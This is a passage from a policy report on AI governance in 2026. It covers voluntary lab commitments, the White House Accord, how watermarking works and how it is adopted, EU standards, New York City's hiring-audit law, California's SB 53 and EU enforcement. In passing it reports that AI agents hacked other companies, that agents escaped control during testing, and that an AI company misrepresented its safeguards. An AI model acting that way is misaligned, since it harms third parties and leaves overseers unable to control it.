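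The finding that the framework demands nothing results partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues count a rule as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they say the framework doesn't qualify partly because it is only a PDF file. Hardly any voluntary policy could pass such a test. Their account of the chief executive's powers is more useful, since a company could give its safety group or board a veto without waiting for a law.

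Written commitments are also an imperfect guide to what companies do. OpenAI paused training in 2026 despite intense competition, but only after its agents had hacked into other companies. Anthropic's original promise was meant to take effect earlier, when the danger had appeared only in tests.

### The September proposals

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this.

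Much like Anthropic's policy, the proposal separates steps the company takes alone from steps that depend on others. Anthropic admitted evaluators on its own, which a company can do without losing much speed. Slowing down requires other companies or governments to act too, so Amodei asked for coordination and did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone.

Embedded evaluators could still make coordination easier, because they could notice a skipped test before release and help rivals trust each other's claims. How much they achieve will depend on details that a pledge leaves open, such as whether the company can dismiss them or stop them from publishing. If it can do either, they have little more power than the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

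### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page Accord has four layers of controls, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes.

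The government gave its AI task force 120 days, starting in mid-October, to advise on the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force first asked the president's science advisers to assess risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and who controls AI models and is responsible for them. On 3 December the task force met the signatories of the Accord, and the White House announced dates for carrying it out. The dates below come from the wire report in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The discussion of what remains open is based largely on a legal analysis in the National Law Review.

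| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum has to be |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
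| External auditor | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 | The auditor's qualifications, independence, methods and access |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the teams and auditors | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What directors must do about a serious problem |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They are less useful for judging the quality of the audit. The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so at first there may be no agreed standard to audit against. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, and it doesn't have to publish the results.

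Under the Accord, auditors judge whether a company's controls operate as the company intended. This resembles the certification of management systems under Responsible Care, which had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. Unlike Responsible Care, the Accord also covers monitoring and detection in the models themselves. A demanding auditor could therefore test a safeguard directly, for instance by attempting a forbidden request and seeing whether anyone notices, but a less demanding one could accept a written description of the monitoring.

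The board committee may be more important than it looks. Managers who want to launch a product have reason to play down a bad test result, and the National Law Review notes that the committee gives such results a route to directors who oversee management. However, those directors also have a duty to the company's owners, and the Accord doesn't specify what they should do when safety and profit conflict. The Accord also doesn't limit how fast a company may develop its models, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged.

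The Accord's coverage is also limited. All six signatories are American. Five of them (counting Google DeepMind as part of Google) appear in the Future of Life Institute's index, including its top four companies. Four of the index's five lowest-scoring companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't sign. These four also release open-weight models, which users turned away by the signatories could use instead. Their absence matters less for accidents inside a company's own systems, where the Accord could reduce the risk at each company that carries it out properly.

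### An industry body for standards

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. If they turn these meetings into a permanent standards body, that body could settle some questions the Accord leaves open, such as what access an auditor needs. Companies have the technical knowledge for this, and they can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law.

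The companies would also be writing the rules for their own audits. The company whose model is hardest to approve may have a vote on what auditors check. Companies could reduce this conflict of interest by giving outside experts seats, publishing drafts for comment, and letting someone else decide whether a member has complied. The nuclear operators' institute had a powerful regulator behind it, but the Accord names no federal agency to supervise compliance, according to the National Law Review.

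The big American developers already have a shared organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded in 2023 to support research and comment on public policy. A standards body would need a different kind of authority, the power to tell a paying member that its safeguards were inadequate and to publish that judgement.

### Consequences for breaking a commitment

None of these commitments carries its own penalty for a company that misses a deadline, fails to reach a roadmap goal, or withdraws its embedded evaluators. PYMNTS, a news site on payments and finance, reports that the Accord has no penalties, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding" even after the December meeting.

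The likely consequence is bad publicity, though how much varies widely with the commitment. OpenAI has to announce when it relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, so critics would at least know. Anthropic has promised to publicly grade its progress toward its own goals. An unpublished audit under the Accord gives outsiders much less to react to, unless the auditor or an employee speaks out.

Other institutions can attach consequences that the companies didn't. Some laws now require developers to publish safety frameworks. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its controls into law. Large customers could act sooner by asking for the auditor's report before they sign a contract. Bank supervisors already have this kind of influence over banks. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves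 against AI-driven attacks.

The carmakers kept their braking pledge without the threat of a legal penalty, but the pledge had a numerical target and a yearly public table of each company's progress. The White House could publish a similar table in early 2027, listing whether each of the six companies has an auditor, what the auditor was allowed to examine and how many serious problems remain unresolved. The Accord doesn't require the companies to release the last two, so they would have to agree to do so.

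## Watermarking of AI-generated content

Watermarking, which hides a signal in content so that software can recognise it later, allows an unusually direct comparison between voluntary and compulsory adoption. AI companies mentioned it in their promises to the Biden administration, and OpenAI built a text watermark years before it released one. Researchers also counted how many image generators marked their output without a legal duty to do so. Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to mark what their systems generate.

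### How the marks work

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence these choices slightly. In the simplest version, the key divides the vocabulary into favoured tokens and others before each choice, and the model picks favoured ones a little more often. The text reads normally, but software that has the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured tokens.

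Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary each time. Ordinary text of n tokens will contain about n/2 favoured ones by chance. If a passage contains G of them, the detector computes

z = (G − n/2) / (½√n)

A detector that flags every passage with z above 2.33 wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked text. If a watermarked model picks favoured tokens 60% of the time, this detector catches about 18% of its passages at 50 tokens, 70% at 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) and 96% at 400, because a slight preference is harder to distinguish from chance in a short passage. The signal is also weak in code and short factual answers, where the model often has only one sensible next token.

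Google's SynthID-Text, the best-documented system in use, works a little differently. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the system draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, scores each using the key and the preceding tokens, and picks one through a knockout tournament. In the setting that companies report using, the watermark doesn't change the probability of any single answer, but it does make repeated answers to the same question more alike.

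A positive watermark test means a model using the key being tested probably chose the words. It doesn't show whose ideas they were, since a model that edits a person's draft also leaves a watermark. A negative result proves very little, because the text may be too short, someone may have edited it, or it may come from a model without a watermark.

An image watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, too faint for people to see. A program can add it to a finished picture, or the developer can build it into the random noise that many image models start from. A picture has room for a much stronger signal than a paragraph does. In a small test for *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) applied routine edits to five marked samples each of text, audio, images and video. Detectors still recognised 19 of the 20 edited images and videos, but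 only 1 of the 20 edited texts and recordings.

Signed provenance metadata is a record stored in a file with the picture or sound. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The generator records which tool made the file and what edits followed, then signs the record cryptographically. Anyone can check who signed it and whether someone has altered it since, as with the certificates behind HTTPS. OpenAI notes that camera makers and news organisations are adopting the same standard for their own material, so a record can also support the claim that a photograph is real. But a file can easily lose its metadata, so a missing record is not evidence that a person made the picture.

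### From the generator to the viewer

A watermark can prevent deception only if the generator adds it, the platform keeps it when a user uploads the file, someone runs a detector that finds it, and a person or institution acts on the result. For example, a viewer might not forward a fake, or a moderator might label it.

The table follows 1,000 deceptive images through these steps. The first percentage comes from the study of image generators described below, and the others are invented.

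| Step | Share that passes | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| The generator marks the image | 38% | 380 |
| The platform keeps the mark | 50% | 190 |
| A detector finds it | 80% | 152 |
| Somebody sees the result and acts on it | 40% | 61 |

About 94% of the deceptions succeed, although no single step looks hopeless. If every generator marked its images, the number stopped would rise from 61 to 160. If every platform also kept the marks, it would reach 320. The example assumes that deceivers use the same generators as everyone else. If they are half as likely as others to use one that marks its images, the original 61 falls to about 30.

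Social media platforms often remove the metadata that marks content as AI-generated without meaning to hide its origin. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) reports that they frequently strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. A generator's developer can't make platforms keep the metadata. OpenAI wrote in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that platforms and others who handle files would have to help retain it.

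Losing an image's metadata is less serious if developers also put a watermark in the pixels, which doesn't depend on the metadata. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company now puts both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark in its images and offers a public tool for checking them. InfoQ (2026) reports that the large providers have converged on C2PA for images, audio and video. OpenAI's use of a rival's watermark is a good sign, because a platform needs fewer detectors if generators share a method.

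### Fifty image generators in 2025

Rijsbosch and colleagues chose 50 image generators from search results, an app store and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, one of an ordinary subject and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they read the documentation and ran the available detectors on the images. They judged the marking adequate for 19 of the 50 generators (38%).

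| Type of generator | Number tested | Marked every image | Marked only some | Visible label that users couldn't switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| App using another company's model through an interface | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| App that doesn't disclose its model | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 14 | 5 | 4 |

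Five of the 19 generators that make up the 38% marked only some of their images, so only 28% marked consistently. Six of the 19 relied on metadata alone. Only nine generators added a visible label to the deepfake, and five of those let users turn it off, in some cases by paying. Rijsbosch and colleagues count the other four in the 8% they report for deepfake labelling.

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most companies with their own model marked their images, but the marks often didn't carry over to apps built on those models. Stability AI's own service added a watermark, while many apps that used its models had none that the researchers could find. Because a few developers supply the models for a large part of the market, the researchers suggest building robust marks into the models themselves. Images from these apps would then carry a watermark unless the app maker deliberately removed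 it.

Many of the companies that marked images also run a search engine or a media platform. Rijsbosch and colleagues think these companies may mark images partly for their own benefit, to keep generated images off their platforms or out of the training data for their next model. The researchers attribute the scarcity of visible labels to their effect on users rather than to cost or technical difficulty.

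The study's 38% is a share of generators. ChatGPT and Gemini probably produce far more pictures than most of the small apps, so the share of all generated images with a mark may have been well above 38%. The researchers could also have missed watermarks that a company neither disclosed nor provided a detector for. They examined files straight after downloading them, so the 38% does not measure how many marks survive after images are posted on a platform.

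### OpenAI's text watermark

In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a reliable way to detect text written by ChatGPT but hadn't released it. According to the article, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, the tool had been ready for about a year, and staff had argued over it for roughly two years. One insider said it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

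OpenAI gave its reasons the same day. It considered audio and images more urgent. Its text watermark was accurate and survived small edits, but a determined person could defeat it easily. The watermark might also stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Finally, even a low error rate would produce many false alarms across a huge volume of text.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 500 of which ChatGPT wrote, with a detector that catches 80% of watermarked text and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 400 essays correctly and 95 wrongly, so nearly one flagged student in five is innocent. If ChatGPT wrote only 100 of the essays, the detector will flag 80 correctly and 99 wrongly, so a university that acted on the result alone would accuse more innocent students than guilty ones.

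The company's internal research suggests that it may also have waited for fear of losing users. In an April 2023 survey, included in the documents behind the Journal's article, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one (Willison, 2024). But almost 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). Nobody outside the company can say how much this mattered compared with the published reasons, but a firm that expected to lose even a small share of those users to a rival without a watermark would have had a strong motive to wait.

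Two years later, on 5 October 2026, OpenAI changed its decision for the EU and announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text there over the following weeks, using a new method called textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents this as a response to the AI Act and still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Outside the EU, the watermark is off by default, but customers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on for some models.

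OpenAI still had its earlier doubts. In its own tests on subjects such as psychology, the detector caught about 80% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, when set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. It caught far fewer in mathematics. In a separate test on 400-token passages, light editing cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and heavier editing to 17%. The company says the EU launch lets it learn from real use before going further. But it turned the watermark on by default only where a law required marking, which is good evidence that it did so because of the law.

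### Article 50 and its code of practice

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Organisations that use these systems must say so when they show people a deepfake or publish certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. These duties also apply to systems released under free and open-source licences.

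The duties took effect in stages, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss:

- From 2 August 2026, they applied to new systems.
- Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave them this extra time.
- The requirement that different companies' watermark detection work together applies from 2 February 2027.

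Article 50 covers AI systems, such as apps and websites, but not the models inside them. An app maker who rents a model must therefore ensure that the output is marked, although the model's developer could add a mark far more easily. In 2025, marks went missing in apps built on rented models. OpenAI leaves text watermarking off by default for customers who build on its models, which leaves the work of marking text to the app makers.

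Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice to show companies how to comply, and the European Commission confirmed in July 2026 that following it is an adequate way to do so. For companies that sign, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code, according to the Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Signing therefore has a practical benefit that most of the frontier developers' earlier promises lacked.

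About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, including 56 that had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the marking section, as did Black Forest Labs, whose image models many small apps use.

Signatures are a poor measure of how much content carries a mark, because companies that sell marking tools can sign the same section as companies that generate content. Many of the other signatories are advertising agencies, news sites and consultants. Of the ten companies with their own models in the 2025 study, only OpenAI and Google appear on the November list. The absence of Adobe, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI and xAI doesn't mean that they break the law, since they have the same legal duty without the code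 and all five already marked their images in 2025. The list also can't show whether the small apps, which were the main gap, mark their content.

### Text watermarks since August 2026

Three large developers now watermark text, and they started under different legal conditions.

| Company | Start | Text with a watermark by default | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024, before any EU duty | Gemini's consumer products | By application for the deployed models |
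| Anthropic | Models released after 2 August 2026 | All generated text | Public interface planned |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the same law, but only Anthropic extended its watermark to all customers, who cannot switch it off. A regional law can therefore change a product everywhere or only within the region, depending on which the company finds easier or more attractive.

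Anthropic's customers reacted angrily to its watermark. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and many complained that the watermark would damage code or secretly identify users. Anthropic replied that the watermark did not affect quality and contained no identifying information. Google had introduced the same kind of watermark two years earlier with much less public attention, so the method alone doesn't explain the reaction.

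Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested whether watermarking lowers quality, using the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. They compared answers to 500 questions with and without the watermark, and also compared two sets of unmarked answers that differed only in the random seed used to generate them. The watermark changed the prose no more than a new seed did. On 364 programming problems, 61.8% of one model's attempts succeeded with the watermark and 61.4% without it. The other model's success rate fell from 63.8% without the watermark to 60.7% with it, a small but real loss.

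Detection was the weaker result. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56–59% of 400-token ones. On code it did barely better than guessing, scoring a watermarked program above an unwatermarked one only about 56% of the time. More than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.

OpenAI reported about 80% and 95% for the same lengths and false-alarm rate, but that doesn't prove textGrain is twice as good. Nemecek and colleagues used different models, questions and detectors from OpenAI's, and OpenAI, which has to comply, produced its own figures. OpenAI also says textGrain matched or beat SynthID-Text in its own comparison. Without a common test, a regulator has no good way to check that claim or decide which result is good enough.

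Nemecek and colleagues regard this lack of verification as the main failure. An outsider can't get matched answers from Claude with and without the watermark, and no company discloses whether it turns the watermark off for predictable text such as code. The complaint about surveillance is even harder to settle. The published method puts no user information into the text, but a company that gave each customer a separate key could trace a passage by checking which key detects its watermark. Only someone with access to the company's key records could rule that out.

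Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies. A company could adopt two on its own, by releasing matched outputs with a detector that reports a score and by disclosing its settings. The other three require institutions that no single company can create: audits by an accredited body, a shared test protocol, and a common way to submit text to every company's detector. The code of practice commits its signatories to provide detection, but Nemecek and colleagues say it doesn't specify any of these arrangements.

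### Technique or institutions

Nemecek and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that lawmakers may have demanded more than engineers could deliver. The AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, but no rule or standard specifies how much editing a mark must survive. The code names no preferred technique because no single one has all four properties. In *AI Text Watermarking*, a news report on textGrain, Desmarais concludes that without a clear legal benchmark, it is uncertain whether the watermark satisfies the law. A company can therefore install a weak mark and still claim to comply.

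Broadly worded laws are normal, however. The US Clean Air Act, one of the paper's examples, directs an agency to set pollution limits instead of setting them itself. Watermarking lacks this next layer, a standard with numerical requirements. The paper also describes a working model from computer security. Accredited private laboratories, rather than the companies themselves, test encryption products against a published standard. The US standards agency NIST then validates the results and lists them publicly, and government buyers require validated products.

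The 2026 study, which shares two of the paper's three authors, puts more weight on institutions. The two positions are compatible, because how much institutions can help depends on the kind of content. Watermarking already works fairly well for images and video, where better tests, app makers who add the marks and platforms that keep them would help more than a stronger watermark. In short text and code, watermarking is limited by the number of free choices the model has, which no auditor can change. Long prose falls between these cases. The code of practice seems to accept the limit on short text, since it doesn't require watermarks in free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens.

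People can avoid watermarks by choosing a generator that doesn't add them, such as an open-weight model on their own computer, and neither better institutions nor a better technique will do much to stop them. Brookings, a Washington think tank, expected watermarking mainly to help identify content from popular models and to be of limited use in high-stakes settings. Watermarking is still worth having, because much misleading content probably spreads through people who forward a picture without knowing where it came from, and a label could help them. But a journalist or election official who finds no watermark on a suspicious video has learned almost nothing about where it came from.

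The EU could find out fairly cheaply how much the law has changed marking practices. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection software, so a regulator could run the same test on the same kinds of generator now that the December deadline has passed. It could also post the marked images on the largest platforms and record how many still carry a mark and how many show ordinary users a label. These tests would replace two of the guesses in the chain with measurements.

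## Laws, standards and audits in practice

Compulsory adoption depends on a legislature to set a duty, a standards body to specify what meets it, an auditor to check whether a company has complied, and an authority to impose consequences if it hasn't. The EU's watermarking duty, for example, is in force, but no standard yet specifies how much editing a watermark has to survive.

A law can fail for lack of standards, checks or enforcement. If it requires "accurate" hiring software and no standard defines accuracy, each company can choose the test on which its software does best. If nobody checks, a company only has to claim that it complied. If the authority rarely acts, a company that cares only about money will comply only when complying costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

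### Harmonised standards in the EU

EU product laws usually contain short, general requirements. The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities have to assume their products meet the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may use another method, but they have to prove that it meets the law.

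The AI Act applies this system to high-risk AI, which includes software for hiring, credit decisions and marking exams. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which engineers can't test until somebody chooses a measure and a threshold. The standards matter more because most developers of high-risk systems will assess their own products. Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do so only if they follow the standards in full. Otherwise, an independent body must assess the system.

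In 2023 the Commission asked standards committees to deliver the AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Most duties for high-risk AI were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, giving the missing standards as a main reason. The amending law moved the first date back 16 months to 2 December 2027 and the second 12 months to 2 August 2028, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms.

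The law was also delayed because companies lobbied for more time and many member states were slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. But the missing standards made the case for delay much stronger, since it is hard to defend fining a company for failing a test that doesn't exist yet. Companies employ many of the experts who write the standards, and some of those companies benefit from delay, which gives them a reason to slow the work. The EU could reduce this risk by preparing fallback rules, which the Act allows the Commission to adopt itself when standards are late or inadequate.

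### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers judge whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, the law has required employers who screen candidates with an automated tool to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 30% of men and 24% of women to the next round, the women's impact ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8. US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and relies on publication to pressure employers.

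For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators check what 391 employers told job seekers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, the tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or override a conclusion based on other factors. An employer who gives a manager's opinion the same weight as the software's score can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone. If an employer's website shows no audit, the employer may use no tool, use an exempt tool or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider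 can't tell these cases apart.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers' discretion over whether their tools are exempt could produce the same result. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If those 50 decide that their tools are exempt, the public will see only the other 50 audits, all with ratios of at least 0.8.

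Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

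The department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing. Rejected candidates who don't know that software read their applications have no reason to complain about it, so the worst violations are the least likely to produce complaints.

An employer can owe up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool on 250 days could therefore cost about $374,000. If an audit costs $20,000 (an invented figure), a chance of just over 5% of paying that fine would make the audit cheaper on average than skipping it. The city could therefore have made auditing the cheaper choice for many employers with a modest number of inspections.

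Better enforcement still wouldn't make the audits very informative. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can leave some historical data out of the audit if they disclose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also found problems with the law's data requirements, its coverage of demographic groups and the impact ratio. Both researchers work for an audit company that sells compliance software, so they have an interest in more thorough audits, but a simple example supports their criticism of the ratio. A tool that chose candidates at random would score close to 1 for every large group, even though it would be useless for hiring.

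### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most demanding duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Duty of a large frontier developer | Who sees the result |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | The public |
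| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Give certain employees a way to report dangers inside the company | The company |

The main change from the voluntary system is that a developer can now be penalized for breaking its own framework. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*. But SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause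 more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The company gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision. But lawyers at any developer now have grounds to object to a firm commitment that the law doesn't require.

Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, before it had to. The law holds companies to the frameworks they write, so ambiguous wording can determine whether a company has broken it. In February 2026, Fortune reported the first public accusation of a breach. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required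 them only if such a model could also work independently for long periods, and said it would clarify the wording.

It is also unclear who would discover a breach. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals included third-party audits, which the final law left out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

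SB 53 relies heavily on whistleblowers, but its rules for protecting them are narrow. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains a model but has no safety duties may notice a skipped test and not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a suspected violation of law, but SB 53 also protects covered staff who report a serious catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

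SB 53's incident-reporting duty failed its first prominent test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public instead.

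State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models, and critics objected to its new liability for harm.

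In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would cover cases like the July hack but would still leave the monitoring to the developer.

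On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack and similar incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the two claims use older laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is 400 times that amount.

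The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI told the press that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had shared information constructively.

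If the state wins, safety statements may become enforceable much as advertising claims are, even where no AI law applies. That would make public promises more meaningful but could also discourage companies from making them. The case also shows how little routine information SB 53 gives the state, since the Attorney General had to use subpoenas to ask about most of the incidents.

Outsiders will learn slightly more starting in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services begins publishing yearly reports on critical incidents. These reports will be anonymized and will combine information from several developers. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts the underlying reports from the state's public records law. This confidentiality may make developers more willing to report openly, but it also keeps customers and researchers from checking any one company's record.

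California is already changing its approach. Newsom has signed two bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for agents that escape control, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. Neither the New York nor the Illinois law has been tested, but the Illinois law could provide some evidence on whether audits add much to a duty to publish.

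### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't depend on the delayed high-risk standards. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and take steps to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers large enough to affect society as a whole.

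A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that the first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code restricted innovation, but it has the same legal duties as the signatories. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards are ready, but only a harmonised standard gives them the formal presumption of conformity.

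The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year, but gained the power to do so on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can commission independent evaluations, with access to source code, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

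So far the European Commission has mostly described cooperation. In a public answer about its new powers, it says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are applying it, and that the AI Office has received information from them and held technical meetings on how they assess and reduce risks.

Private meetings can improve safety, because a developer may tell a regulator about a weakness it would never disclose publicly. But they also make it hard for the public to judge the regulator's work. If the AI Office persuaded a company to delay a risky release, the public might not know the office had acted. The Commission could publish how many models it has examined, how many problems it has found and how many companies have corrected them, without naming anyone.

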